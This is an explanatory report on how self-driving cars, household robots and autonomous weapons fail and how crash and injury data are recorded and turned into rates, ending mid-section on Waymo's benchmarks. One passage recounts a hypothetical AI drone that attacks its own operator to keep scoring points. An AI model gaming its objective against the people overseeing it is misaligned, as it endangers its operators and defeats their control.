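# How self-driving cars, household robots and autonomous weapons fail, and how often

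## What counts as an autonomous machine, and what counts as a failure

Autonomous machines act in the physical world without a person controlling them from moment to moment. Self-driving cars carry passengers through city traffic with nobody at the wheel, robot vacuums and mowers work while their owners are out, and some weapons pick out and fire at targets after a soldier has switched them on. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2019) describes autonomous robotic systems as operating without human intervention, based on their interaction with their environment. The ICRC was writing about weapons, but it drew on experience with civilian machines, and its description fits all of these examples.

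People want to know how these machines fail and how often. Fiction has also led them to ask whether anything on record resembles machines acting together against people. The evidence is strong for one robotaxi operator and thin for household robots, and there are almost no figures on how much anyone uses autonomous weapons. Counting failures requires deciding which machines to include and which events are failures, and both decisions are harder than they look.

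### Sensing, deciding, acting

An autonomous machine repeats three steps, usually many times a second. Sensors measure the surroundings, software uses the measurements to choose one of the actions its designers provided for, and motors, brakes or a firing mechanism carry it out. Engineers call the second step "deciding", which doesn't imply that the machine understands anything.

A robotaxi's cameras, radar and laser scanners detect a shape at the kerb. The software classifies the shape as a pedestrian, predicts that it will step into the road and plans a slower path, and the car brakes. A robot vacuum uses a much simpler process. An infrared sensor points at the floor, and when the reflection disappears at the top of the stairs, the wheels reverse. On a warship, the radar of an air-defence gun detects a fast object approaching the ship, a computer finds that its speed and heading match those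 of an incoming missile, and the gun fires.

Things can go wrong at any step. Dirt can block the sensor, the software can attach the wrong label to a good measurement, or the brakes can respond late to a correct command. Designers can automate some steps and leave the rest to people, so the useful question about any machine is which steps a person still performs. Soldiers call a weapon's loop a "detect-to-engage" sequence or kill chain. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, lists its functions as acquiring and tracking possible targets, identifying them, ranking them, timing the shot and guiding the munition in (CNAS, 2021). The US military eventually built weapons that performed all of these functions autonomously.

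### Who is driving

The standards body SAE International classifies the automation of cars on a scale of six levels. The columns below follow its *Automated Driving*, an early summary of the scale.

| Level | Who steers and controls speed | Who watches the road | Who takes over when the automation cannot cope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Human | Human | Human |
| 1 | Human and system share the work | Human | Human |
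| 2 | System | Human | Human |
| 3 | System, within set conditions | System | Human, when the system asks |
| 4 | System, within set conditions | System | System |
| 5 | System, wherever a human could drive | System | System |

For a record of failures, the most important distinction is between Level 2 and Level 4. At Level 2, which is driver assistance, the car steers and brakes, but the driver supervises throughout and must be ready to take control "with or without warning", according to *Levels of Automation* by the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, a carmakers' group. Its example is a feature that keeps the car in its lane and at a distance from the vehicle ahead in a motorway jam. At Level 4, an automated driving system (ADS) does all the driving within set conditions and doesn't rely on a human to respond. Robotaxis with an empty driver's seat are Level 4. Level 3 is harder to place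 because the ADS drives but a person must respond when it requests help. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) applies the term ADS to Levels 3 to 5 and excludes systems that only warn the driver from the scale.

These levels describe the role that the design assigns to each party, not what people actually do. Under an earlier edition of the taxonomy (SAE International, 2016), a driver who stops watching the road while adaptive cruise control is on still has the role of driver "even while s/he is neglecting it". *Driving Automation Definitions*, a plain-language guide, offers the rule of thumb that anyone the system relies on to pay attention is still driving. This rule is clear enough for assigning duties but less helpful for explaining a crash, because a driver with little to do for an hour may well stop paying attention, and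 the feature's designers could have foreseen that.

### Who picks the target

*Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (ICRC, 2026) defines an autonomous weapon as one that selects targets and applies force to them without human intervention. After a person activates the weapon, its sensors register heat, movement, shape, speed, weight or radio signals, and it strikes when the readings match a "target profile", a generalised description such as the radar signature of a type of military vehicle. The person who activated it cannot know exactly what it will hit, or when or where.

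The US Department of Defense's directive on autonomous weapons, *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), defines them in almost the same words, as weapons that, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". Neither definition requires artificial intelligence. Wood (2023), in *Rise of the Machines or Just a Routine Test?*, treats the two as a single definition and notes that it covers a lot of old equipment, including the Phalanx, an anti-missile gun that many navies have used for decades.

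The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) counts a landmine as an unsophisticated autonomous weapon because it fires when a sensor registers weight or contact. But the American directive, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), does not apply to mines. A casualty count that strictly followed the ICRC definition would probably consist mostly of mine victims and reveal little about drones.

A drone diving on a truck looks much the same from the ground whether a person or software chose the target. In remote piloting, an operator elsewhere flies the drone using its camera and picks the target. In a machine-guided final approach, the operator still picks the target, but software flies the last stretch, which helps when jamming cuts the radio link. For example, Ukraine's defence ministry says that operators of Ukrainian interceptor drones select the incoming aircraft and order the engagement,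 and the interceptor then guides itself in (Outlook India, 2026). The ICRC does not count "locking on" to a target that a person has already chosen as autonomy in the relevant sense, and the Department of Defense calls such weapons semi-autonomous. The third case is machine target selection, the only one in which the weapon meets the definition.

Military writers describe the same differences by the human's place in the loop. A human "in the loop" approves each target, while a human "on the loop" watches, and can stop, a weapon that can select targets and fire by itself. The Phalanx and similar systems normally run with a human on the loop, because a missile may arrive too fast for anyone to approve each shot. The Pentagon exempts such supervised defensive systems from the senior review it requires for other autonomous weapons. According to the ICRC, almost all autonomous weapons now in use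 have a human supervisor who can intervene, and most operate where there are no civilians. A good record in those conditions would be weak evidence of how the same weapons would perform near a town.

A weapon's model often does not determine whether it counts as autonomous. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* discusses the Altius, a drone from the American company Anduril that can reportedly carry out a whole mission by itself. The company has marketed it with an operator on the loop, but its chief executive said in 2023 that the operator makes the final call on each target, which puts the human in the loop. Anyone recording a failure would need to know which mode the crew had chosen. Anews, a Turkish news outlet, notes that public information often does not establish how far humans were involved in an attack.

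Some cases stay unclear even with full information. The Pentagon lets a semi-autonomous weapon attack a "specific target group" that an operator has selected, such as a particular formation of tanks. In a hypothetical example from Just Security, a brigade launches a drone swarm at a formation that aerial reconnaissance detected twenty minutes earlier, but the formation scatters before the drones arrive. The Pentagon's directive doesn't make clear whether a person has chosen the targets if the drones then hunt for single tanks that supposedly belonged to the formation. The White House ordered the Pentagon in 2026 to review and update the directive within 90 days, so its wording may change.

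Governments have done only a little better together. In early September 2026 a United Nations expert group adopted a report that characterises lethal autonomous weapons. *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), an article on EJIL: Talk!, the blog of the European Journal of International Law, has the sceptical subtitle "Consensus Without Agreement?". In *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), Human Rights Watch welcomed the characterisation but reported that the final text had lost its references to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. Human Rights Watch campaigns for a treaty and reads the text in that light, but anyone measuring how often such weapons fail would need reliability and traceability.

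### Four kinds of failure

The Department of Defense defines failure as any actual or perceived loss of intended function, or any inability of a system to perform as intended or designed. The causes it lists include human error, faulty interaction between people and machines, coding errors, jamming, decoys and unanticipated situations. This broad definition suits an organisation trying to prevent accidents. For counting, it helps to sort the events into four categories, which apply to cars and vacuums as well as weapons.

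The simplest kind of failure is a malfunction, in which a part or program does not work as its designers intended and even the manufacturer would call it a fault. Examples include a laser scanner that goes dead, a wheel motor that jams, or a line of code that crashes the computer.

Sometimes a machine fails even though every part works to specification, because the specification is wrong. The best-known example is hypothetical. In 2023 Tucker Hamilton, a US Air Force colonel, described an AI drone that scored points for destroying air-defence sites and therefore attacked the operator who was withholding permission to fire. Wood recounts that the Air Force denied having run any such simulation, and that Hamilton then called it a thought experiment. The imagined drone correctly follows a scoring rule that its designers wrote badly. A more ordinary example would be a weapon that strikes a tractor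 because the tractor fits the profile of an armoured vehicle. The software has done what it was programmed to do, but the Pentagon would still call the result an "unintended engagement", meaning force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend to target.

In a third group of cases, a person makes the last mistake, but the machine made that mistake likely. For example, a display may hide which mode is active, or an alarm may sound so often that the crew ignores it. People also tend to accept a machine's output when other evidence should make them doubt it, which psychologists call automation bias. Cases involving inattentive Level 2 drivers often belong in this group too. An investigator who attributes these cases only to human error correctly identifies the last mistake but misses the part of the cause that an engineer could change.

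Deliberate misuse is a separate category because someone intends the harm. An owner may use a working machine to attack a neighbour, or an intruder may take control of it. Jamming and decoys are also hostile acts, but they fit less neatly because an enemy who blinds a weapon may not care what it hits instead. Under the American definitions, a commander who knowingly sends a working weapon against civilians has caused neither a failure nor an unintended engagement, though a count of the dead would include the victims.

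An invented example shows how much the sorting matters. Suppose a town's robotaxis are involved in twenty injuries in a year. A braking fault causes four of them. In nine, the taxi brakes hard for someone standing at the kerb, as its designers intended, and the car behind runs into it. In five, the taxi requests remote assistance, and a tired employee looking at a murky image approves a route through roadworks. Remote assistance staff answer the taxi's queries or suggest a path, but don't drive it. In the last two, a vandal has taped over a sensor.

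In this example, honest totals differ by a factor of five. The company can report four failures, an engineer who includes bad design counts thirteen, and a safety researcher who adds the remote-assistance errors counts eighteen. The local hospital has treated all twenty injuries. If the police blame the driver behind for every rear-end collision, nine of those injuries may never be recorded against the robotaxis.

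### From a count to a rate

An injury count is hard to interpret without the exposure, which is the amount of activity in which an incident could have happened. For a car, the natural measure of exposure is miles. Twenty injuries in half a million miles would be alarming, but twenty in fifty million miles would be a rate one hundredth as high. The base rate is the number of incidents of a defined kind divided by the exposure. Judging a base rate also requires a benchmark, such as the rate for human drivers on the same streets.

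A car's miles are easy to log. The equivalent for a robot vacuum would be operating hours, which a manufacturer may know but outsiders generally do not. Weapons are harder still, because it is unclear what to measure. A ship's gun can stand armed for months and fire once. If that shot hits a friendly aircraft, the gun has failed in 100% of its engagements, but only once in thousands of armed hours. Armed hours matter to a pilot flying past, and the ICRC's legal position also leans towards them, because it holds that commanders must make sure every possible strike is lawful throughout the area and period in which the weapon is active.

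Rates per machine also don't show whether machines fail separately or together. In 2007 the computers of six American F-22 fighters crashed as the aircraft crossed the international date line, which Wood retells as a lesson about testing. The jets had pilots, but a fleet without them could fail in the same way. All six ran the same code and met the same condition, so this was a common-cause failure, in which one fault disables many units at once. Coordinated harm would require several machines to act together towards a shared goal. That goal can still be a person's, as with the teams of drones that Anduril advertises as working together under one human operator. The record would resemble the fiction only if investigators found machines that had worked together to hurt people when no person had set them that goal.

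## How civilian incidents are recorded

Suppose a delivery van runs into the back of a robotaxi at walking speed. Nobody goes to hospital, and the van drives off with a scratched bumper. Whether the collision appears in a public database depends on which company runs the taxi, what the repair costs and which state it happens in. If a robot vacuum trips its owner, the injury is instead recorded through hospital coding, and the record may not show that a robot was involved.

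### From the kerb to the federal file

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, issued its Standing General Order (SGO) in June 2021. The "early warning" reports it already received were little help in monitoring automated features. According to NHTSA's *Supporting Statements Part A* (2026), manufacturers filed these reports quarterly, only after someone had alleged a defect, and did not identify which cars had automated features.

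The current rules are in NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), which took effect on 16 June 2025. They apply only to companies the agency has named, not to private owners. There are 106 such companies, according to NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission to the Office of Management and Budget* (2026). A named company must consider whether to report a crash if it happened on a public road and the automated driving system or driver assistance was on at any point in the 30 seconds before impact, so a crash is not exempt because a human took over at the last second. The definition of a crash includes a collision between two other vehicles if the car's braking contributed to it, even if the car itself touched nothing.

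The reporting deadline depends on how severe the crash is. The company has five calendar days to report a crash if anyone dies or goes to hospital for treatment, if an airbag deploys, or if any vehicle in the crash hits a "vulnerable road user", which includes pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists. For an ADS, the five-day deadline also applies if any of the vehicles is towed away. Milder ADS crashes go into a monthly report if the damage will probably exceed $1,000. If the damage is below that amount, the company reports the crash only if its car was the sole vehicle involved or struck something.

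The robotaxi's operator may or may not have to report the collision with the van to federal regulators. If the impact ruined a laser scanner, the repair almost certainly exceeds the $1,000 reporting threshold, and the operator must file a report by the 15th of the following month. If it only scuffed the two bumpers, the operator doesn't have to file because the van hit the robotaxi. The operator would have had to report the same scuff if the robotaxi had hit the van.

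The filing deadline runs from when the company receives "notice" of a crash, which can be a signal from the car, a complaint, a lawsuit or a news story. The company must file whether or not it has verified the claim, and late or untruthful filing can bring a fine of up to $27,874 per violation per day. A robotaxi operator usually knows about a crash within moments because it monitors its own fleet, but the maker of a privately owned car with driver assistance may never hear of one. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, the web page that accompanies the data, warns that a manufacturer with good telemetry may report more crashes than a rival just because it learns of more.

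NHTSA publishes the reports monthly. Companies may ask it to withhold three fields as confidential: the software version, whether the car was operating in conditions it was designed for, and the written narrative of the crash. Outsiders trying to work out why the car failed often need the last two most.

### The 2025 amendment

Until June 2025, companies had to report every ADS crash, however slight. They had to report the worst crashes within one day and update the report within ten. NHTSA then extended the one-day deadline to five days because its follow-up often started several days later, and because companies tended to contact it directly about notable crashes. It also stopped requiring both the developer and the operator of a car to report the same crash, unless they had different information, and dropped the monthly filings in which companies confirmed that they had nothing to report.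 Companies no longer have to report a driver-assistance crash only because a vehicle was towed.

The $1,000 threshold matters most for crash counts, because it creates a break in the monthly ADS figures in mid-2025 that has nothing to do with driving. It also changes the mix of reported crashes, since NHTSA designed the limits to filter out many incidents in which another vehicle hit a stationary ADS car. The proportion of reports in which the ADS car hit something should therefore rise even if the software stays the same. NHTSA accepts that automation can contribute to a crash while the car is stationary, but after reading thousands of reports it considers minor bumps less likely to reveal a defect. That is a fair choice for an agency with limited staff, but it loses some of the evidence on whether robotaxis stop in ways that drivers behind them don't anticipate.

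The order runs for three years from its issue in April 2025. In May 2026 NHTSA asked the White House budget office to renew the approval that federal paperwork law requires for collecting the data. The agency had received fourteen comments, many proposing changes, but left the order unchanged. It plans to turn the order into a permanent regulation. For planning purposes, it expects about 5,425 ADS reports and 3,704 driver-assistance reports a year.

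### Counting for compliance, counting for comparison

The federal form has no field for the miles a fleet has driven. In April 2026, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS, 2026), a research body that US insurers fund, asked NHTSA to require monthly mileage by location. IIHS had just tried to use the federal data to study crash rates. It discarded 25% of the unique records because the event was not on a public road, a person was driving, or there was no crash. It then set aside 78% of the remainder as milder than the crashes people normally report to police, which left about one record in six.

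NHTSA declined, describing the order as an early-warning mechanism and not a programme for "apples-to-apples" comparison. It added that it could ask for mileage during an investigation. Similarly, a presentation by NHTSA staff to fellow engineers on 1,493 ADS crashes included the statement "no safety claims are being made" on one of its opening slides (Espeland, 2026).

Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026) generalize this caution in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation*. A regulator that wants to catch defects needs prompt reports of individual events. Ranking companies also requires that the recorded event represent the quality being judged, that the exposure be known, that the fleets work in similar conditions, and that the companies notice and log events in similar ways. A dataset can be accurate and complete for the regulator's purpose and still meet none of these four conditions.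 Lin and colleagues also point out that the operator usually holds the mileage and telemetry needed for a proper comparison, and has an interest in the result.

California's records illustrate the problem better than the federal ones because they include miles driven. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles has long required companies testing there to report, within ten days, any collision that hurts someone or damages property. It has also required them to report each year how many miles they drove in autonomous mode and how many "disengagements" they had, meaning times when the test driver took over for safety or the system gave up control after a fault. For years, journalists ranked companies by the ratio of disengagements to miles.

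A company's disengagement rate depends heavily on how it tests. One company might keep to quiet suburban roads, tell its drivers to intervene only in an emergency, and record one disengagement every 30,000 miles. Another might send prototypes downtown at rush hour, tell its drivers to take over at the first doubt, and record one every 1,000 miles. The second company would look thirty times worse, even though its testing policy is safer and its software may be better. Because a takeover prevents whatever would have happened next, the count also can't be used to tell how many disengagements averted a crash. Once a company removes the driver, nobody is there to take over, so the measure is no longer available when the public starts riding.

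Lin and colleagues add that the department presents the reports as records of each permit holder's activity, not as comparisons between companies. The reports have excluded testing on private roads, in simulation and in other states, and the rules for testing have differed from those for commercial service. California has since adopted regulations that extend safety reporting beyond disengagements, which will make it hard to compare older years with newer ones.

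### What the federal file can show without mileage

The federal data can support comparisons that need no denominator. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026), a single-author preprint, compares the mix of crash types among ADS cars that have crashed with the mix among human drivers. Much of the work is establishing what the federal file contains.

| Step | Records left |
|---|---|
| All ADS filings, 2021 to August 2026 | 3,773 |
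| Latest version of each report only | 3,336 |
| ADS confirmed as engaged | 3,253 |
| Parking lots removed | 3,031 |
| Reports of the same crash merged | 2,668 |
| Non-crashes, private property and manual driving removed after reading the narratives | 2,450 |
| Crashes from 2021 to 2024 only | 828 |

Counting each filing as a crash overstates the total by about half. The last cut is included because the human comparison comes from a national sample of police-reported crashes that ends in 2024. NHTSA is planning for more ADS reports each year than it received in the first five years combined.

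Companies fill in the form's driver-type field differently for cars with nobody driving. Waymo, the largest US robotaxi operator, enters "None", while Cruise, the robotaxi company that General Motors shut down, entered "Remote (Commercial / Test)". Selecting only "None" gives 456 crashes in Jang's 2021–2024 window, 455 of them Waymo's. Including both codes gives 576, of which 79% are Waymo's. But the remote code can also mean that a person was steering remotely. UA.News' *Five Tesla crashes recorded in the US during remote control*, relaying the car site Electrek, describes Tesla reports under that code in which remote staff had taken control before the car hit a parked SUV and a dumpster. These crashes fall outside that window, but they will complicate any later study that treats the two codes as equivalent.

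Tows are also a misleading measure of how serious a crash was, although police and researchers often use them that way. In the ADS file, only the automated car was towed in 791 crashes, and the other vehicle was towed in 159, although the automated car is typically stationary when the other vehicle hits it. Jang attributes the imbalance to fleet operators, who tow any car that cannot resume driving itself, even if the only damage is a knocked sensor. If any tow counts as serious, reversing crashes appear to make up 10.3 times as large a share of serious ADS crashes as of serious human ones. If only the other vehicle's tow counts, no reversing crashes remain in the sample.

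Operators also write a narrative of each crash. Jang had a language model assign a crash type from each narrative, and its answers matched the form's fixed fields 74% of the time. The model did much worse at identifying who hit whom. Jang instructed it to go by the geometry alone, but it identified only 7 of the 26 crashes in which the recorded contact points showed the ADS car as the striking vehicle. The operators' framing seems to have influenced the model, and it might influence a hurried human reader too. Operators also omit facts from the narratives. Among crashes in which the form names a police agency, 46% had narratives that mentioned neither the police nor anything else that would make the crash reportable. Jang therefore used the fixed fields to determine who struck whom. Operators fill those in too, but a box for the point of contact leaves less room for framing.

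Two differences appeared under every definition Jang tried. The share of single-vehicle crashes, such as running into a pole, was 0.19 to 0.56 times as large among driverless ADS crashes as among human ones. For crashes in which one vehicle turns across another's path, typically a left turn in front of oncoming traffic, the share was 0.23 to 0.46 times as large. The single-vehicle result is better supported, because the fixed fields identify such crashes directly and the model's errors had made the gap look smaller than it was. No fixed field identifies turn-across-path crashes, so Jang used recorded turning movements as a rough substitute. The gap then narrowed, and it disappeared once Jang reweighted the human sample to match the conditions in which ADS cars drive.

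A smaller share of single-vehicle crashes does not necessarily mean fewer of them. Suppose human drivers have 100 crashes over some distance, 20 of them single-vehicle. Over the same distance, a robotaxi fleet has the same 100 crashes plus 100 rear-end collisions provoked by its odd braking. Its single-vehicle share is 10% instead of 20%, a ratio of 0.5, even though it has had just as many single-vehicle crashes. Jang states that the method cannot show whether ADS cars crash more or less often than people do.

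The rear-end result comes a little closer to answering that question. It uses a technique called quasi-induced exposure, which treats the struck vehicles as a rough sample of the traffic, since anyone can end up in front of an inattentive driver. The striking ratio is the number of times a group of drivers hit others divided by the number of times others hit them. For human drivers it is 1. In the more serious rear-end crashes, the ratio for driverless ADS cars was 0.121 (95% confidence interval 0.05 to 0.23), meaning they were hit about eight times for each time they hit someone else. Excluding Waymo gives a similar estimate, 0.143, but the interval runs from 0 to 0.45, which is too wide to conclude much about other companies.

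Robotaxis may invite rear-end collisions by braking abruptly, which would inflate the number of times others hit them and make the ratio look better than their driving deserves. Jang replies that the ADS cars in rear-end crashes were stationary at impact no more often than human-driven ones (52% against 65%). This doesn't settle the matter, because a car that brakes sharply and is hit while still slowing down is not stationary.

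Empty cars also distort the injury figures. Just over half of the driverless crashes involved an ADS car with no passengers, who are the people most likely to report a sore neck. In the sample that Jang used to compare severity, someone was hurt in 28% of the ADS crashes and 66% of the crashes involving human drivers. Counting only occupied ADS cars raises the ADS figure to 44%, so empty cars account for about 42% of the apparent gap.

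### Injuries at home

Household robots have no equivalent of the SGO. In the United States, the main source on injuries is the National Electronic Injury Surveillance System (NEISS), which the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) runs. Its data come from patients treated at a sample of roughly 100 hospitals with emergency departments, stratified by size and with a separate group for children's hospitals. Coders at each hospital read the emergency records, pick out injuries associated with consumer products, and enter the patient's age, the diagnosis, the body part, one or more product codes and a short narrative.

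Each case has a weight that reflects how many emergency visits nationwide it represents. Adding up the weights for a product code gives an estimated number of injuries a year. This works well for common injuries, such as those involving ladders and bicycles, but badly for rare ones. Eight patients with a weight of 80 each would give an estimate of 640, and one more such patient would raise it by an eighth. The commission treats estimates as unreliable if they are based on fewer than 20 cases or are below 1,200 injuries.

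For robots, the product codes are a bigger obstacle than the sample size. They classify products by purpose, and none appears to isolate robots. A robot vacuum is coded as a vacuum cleaner and a robot mower as a powered mower, so a researcher has to search the narratives for "robot" or a brand name. That search will miss every case in which a nurse wrote only "tripped over vacuum". The system also counts injuries associated with a product, whether or not the product caused them, so someone who falls over a robot that is switched off and charging counts the same as someone whose robot drove into their ankles. It does not record injuries that people treat at home or take only to a family doctor.

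The US Consumer Product Safety Act separately requires makers, importers, distributors and retailers to tell the commission within 24 hours of obtaining information that reasonably supports the conclusion that a product has a defect which could create a substantial hazard, or that it poses an unreasonable risk of serious injury or death. A company that is unsure may investigate first, normally for up to ten working days. This threshold leaves far more to judgement than the SGO's, which requires a carmaker to report an airbag deployment whatever it thinks of the cause. Under the Act, a vacuum maker has to decide whether three scorched batteries amount to a defect. The law also restricts what the commission can publish about a named manufacturer, so most of these reports are not made public unless a recall follows.

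A recall notice usually gives the number of units sold, the number of incidents the company knows of and any injuries. These figures are the closest thing to a public incident rate, but they count an unused machine the same as one that runs every day. Recalls also cover only products that someone has already judged dangerous, so they don't show how often other products fail.

Since December 2024, the European Union's General Product Safety Regulation has required manufacturers to report accidents in which their products kill someone or seriously harm their health. A manufacturer that learns of such an accident must notify the authorities of the country where it happened, without undue delay, through an online portal. National authorities share measures against dangerous products through a rapid alert system called Safety Gate. Its public website lists the product, the hazard and the remedy,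 but not the accident notifications, and the alerts do not generally show how much the product was used.

### Incidents in the news

Some collections begin with news stories. The best known is the AI Incident Database, maintained by a non-profit and open to the public since 2020. Anyone can report an event in which an AI system allegedly harmed, or nearly harmed, people, property or the environment. Editors check each submission and group stories about the same event under one incident number. The database has no severity threshold and covers any kind of machine in any country, so it can include incidents that regulators' forms don't cover, such as those involving a delivery robot on a pavement or a security robot in a shopping centre.

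The database's weakness is that journalists choose the sample, and they write about deaths, famous companies and new kinds of incident. They report the first robotaxi that drives into wet concrete but probably not the tenth, so a type of failure can appear in the database less often as it becomes more common. English-language coverage dominates, and a burst of public interest in AI can raise the count even if the machines haven't changed. The database is therefore a good source on how machines fail but a poor one on how often. It can also serve as a check on official records. NHTSA compares media reports with company filings to see whether anyone has failed to report. Outsiders rely on the press far more for autonomous weapons, because armed forces publish no comparable incident files.

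The table sets out the civilian schemes side by side, with California's rules as they stood before the recent revision.

| Scheme | Who has a duty to report | Threshold | Published exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGO, automated driving systems | Named manufacturers and operators | Death, hospital treatment, vulnerable road user hit, airbag or tow; otherwise damage above $1,000, or any damage if the ADS car was alone or struck something | None |
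| SGO, driver assistance | Named manufacturers | Death, hospital treatment, vulnerable road user hit or airbag | None |
| California collision reports | Companies testing in the state | Any injury or property damage | Test miles, in the separate annual reports |
| California disengagement reports | Companies testing in the state | Takeover for safety or after a fault | Test miles |
| NEISS | Nobody; sampled hospitals supply records | Emergency visit associated with a consumer product | None |
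| US product-defect reports and recalls | Manufacturers, importers, distributors, retailers | Possible substantial hazard, or unreasonable risk of serious injury or death | Units sold, if a recall follows |
| EU accident notifications and Safety Gate | Manufacturers for accidents; national authorities for alerts | Death or serious harm to health; for alerts, a dangerous product | Generally none |
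| AI Incident Database | Nobody | An alleged harm or near-harm that someone has reported publicly | None |

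## Turning incident counts into rates

The federal crash file has no mileage, but Waymo publishes the rider-only miles its cars have driven in each city, meaning miles with no human driver or safety operator on board. It also identifies the crashes it reported under the SGO, so anyone can download both datasets and recalculate the crash rates. The results depend on what Waymo chooses to count and what it compares its rates with. It explains most of these choices on its methodology page.

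For cars, the usual unit is incidents per million miles (IPMM). A fleet with 6 injury crashes in 12 million miles has a rate of 0.5 IPMM. Calculating this rate is easier than judging how much chance affected it or what to compare it with.

### A worked example

Waymo explains its statistics with older figures, which are useful only for showing the arithmetic because its totals have since grown. Over 71.1 million rider-only miles, its cars had 34 crashes in which an airbag deployed in any of the vehicles, a rate of 34 ÷ 71.1 = 0.478 incidents per million miles (IPMM). The benchmark for human drivers was 1.649 IPMM, so average local drivers would have had about 117 such crashes over the same distance (1.649 × 71.1). Waymo's rate was 71% lower than the benchmark, since (0.478 − 1.649) ÷ 1.649 = −0.71.

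Some of that 34 is chance. On a second run over the same streets, the same cars might have had 28 such crashes, or 41. Statisticians usually describe counts like this with the Poisson model, which assumes that events happen independently of one another and at a constant average rate. If the expected number of events is μ, the probability of seeing exactly k of them is:

P(k) = e^(−μ) × μ^k ÷ k!

An "exact" 95% interval contains the values of μ that are reasonably compatible with the observed count. The lower limit is 23.5, the expected count at which the chance of 34 or more crashes is only 2.5%. The upper limit is 47.5, where the chance of 34 or fewer is also 2.5%. Dividing both limits by 71.1 gives a rate between 0.33 and 0.67 IPMM, or 59% to 80% fewer crashes than the benchmark. The 95% means that, over many repetitions, at least 95% of intervals built this way would contain the true rate.

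A common shortcut for a 95% interval is the count plus or minus 1.96 times its square root. For 34 crashes this gives 22.6 to 45.4, which is close to the exact interval. For 2 crashes it gives −0.8 to 4.8, which includes impossible negative values. The exact interval for 2 crashes is 0.2 to 7.2.

The benchmark is also an estimate, so Waymo uses the Clopper-Pearson method to calculate its published intervals for the percentage difference. In effect, the method pools the Waymo and human crashes and tests whether Waymo's share of the crashes is smaller than its share of the miles. In the example, the benchmark covers 17.8 billion miles. Waymo's cars drove 0.4% of the combined miles and had 0.12% of the combined crashes.

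Waymo then recalculated the example with different amounts of human driving. The difference would have been statistically significant with only 10 million benchmark miles, and beyond 100 million the interval hardly changed, because precision depends almost entirely on the smaller group, the robotaxis. A national benchmark is therefore no more useful statistically than one from a large city, and it is less relevant to the streets where the robotaxis drive.

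The interval accounts only for chance, and only if the crashes are independent. If one faulty map update sends thirty cars into the same roadworks, those thirty crashes are closer to one event than to thirty, and counting them as thirty would make the interval much too narrow. The interval also doesn't account for a badly chosen benchmark, which can easily cause a larger error than chance.

### Crashes and crashed cars

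Suppose two cars each drive 100 miles and then hit each other. There has been one crash in 200 miles of driving, or 0.5 crashes per 100 miles. Counting crashed vehicles instead gives two in 200 miles, or 1 per 100 miles, which matches each driver's rate of one crash in 100 miles.

If a robotaxi drives 100 miles and collides with someone else's car, its operator counts only its own miles and its own crashed vehicle, which gives a rate of 1 per 100 miles. An analyst who compares that with the human rate of 0.5 crashes per 100 miles will conclude that the robotaxi crashes twice as often as people do, although it crashed at the same rate as each of the two human drivers. Waymo uses this example to explain why its benchmark counts crashed vehicles rather than crashes.

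The mistake is easy to make because official summaries usually list crashes. In 2022 US police recorded 5,930,496 crashes involving 10,528,849 vehicles, over 3.2 trillion miles of driving. That is 1.9 crashes but 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles, a ratio of about 1.8. If the airbag benchmark in the worked example had been too low by that factor, Waymo's advantage would have shrunk from 71% to about 48%. *Building Scientific Consensus on the Crash Safety Performance of Automated Driving Systems*, by Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, lists several published studies that mixed the two units. Their correction is right, although all five authors work for Waymo, which benefits from it.

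Counting injured people causes a similar problem. When two human-driven cars collide, the number of people hurt in both cars is divided by the miles of both cars, but when a robotaxi collides with a human-driven car, that number is divided by the robotaxi's miles alone. A small fleet would look worse than it is, and would seem to improve as it grew and its cars began to collide with each other. The SGO form records only the worst injury in each crash, so outsiders can't use it to calculate the number of people injured per mile.

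### Crashes that nobody reports

Waymo takes its human benchmark from police records, but people do not report every crash to the police. For injury crashes, it uses an estimate from the NHTSA study *The economic and societal impact of motor vehicle crashes, 2019* (Blincoe, Miller and colleagues, 2023) that about 32% go unreported.

If police records miss 32% of injury crashes, they contain 68% of the true number. Dividing the recorded benchmark by 0.68 corrects for this and raises it by 47%. Adding 32% would be too little. A recorded benchmark of 2.0 injury crashes per million miles becomes 2.94. A robotaxi fleet with a rate of 1.0 would then have 66% fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers, instead of 50% fewer.

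This is a large change to rest on one national estimate. Waymo acknowledges that under-reporting may differ between cities. It also says it has no straightforward way to calculate a confidence interval for the 32%, because the estimate combines police and insurance data with a national telephone survey. If the true share in some city were 20%, the fleet in the example would have 60% fewer injury crashes. A careful study gives the result with and without the correction, so readers can see how much the correction changes it.

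Waymo does not correct for under-reporting of airbag crashes or serious injuries. No estimate of under-reporting exists for airbag crashes, but some probably go unreported, so Waymo's true advantage on that measure may be larger than the published one. Airbag crashes can also be counted the same way in both groups of vehicles, by whether an airbag went off, without anyone having to judge whether a sore neck is an injury.

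Minor collisions are much harder to compare. *RAVE Checklist* (Scanlon, Teoh and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier Waymo study in which 48% of the company's reported crashes changed the vehicles' speed by less than an estimated 1 mph. Human drivers often don't report such minor collisions to the police, so comparing all of a robotaxi's contacts with police-reported human crashes would make the robotaxi look far worse than it is.

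Waymo's comparison also leaves out some crashes that the company has to report to NHTSA. It excludes collisions between two other vehicles that a Waymo car allegedly contributed to without touching either, and crashes in which the Waymo car was parked in a valid space. Police databases don't count such cars as involved, so the exclusions make both sides of the comparison count crashes in the same way. But they also mean that the comparison can't detect a robotaxi that regularly causes other vehicles to crash without being hit itself.

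### Matching the streets

To estimate the human crash rate, Waymo starts with police crash records and state traffic estimates for the counties where it operates, and keeps only passenger vehicles on the types of road its cars use. Its published comparison leaves out freeways, where its cars have still driven few miles. Because a mile downtown is usually riskier than a mile in a quiet suburb, Waymo then weights the human crash rate in each part of a county by the share of its own miles driven there, using a method from Chen and colleagues.

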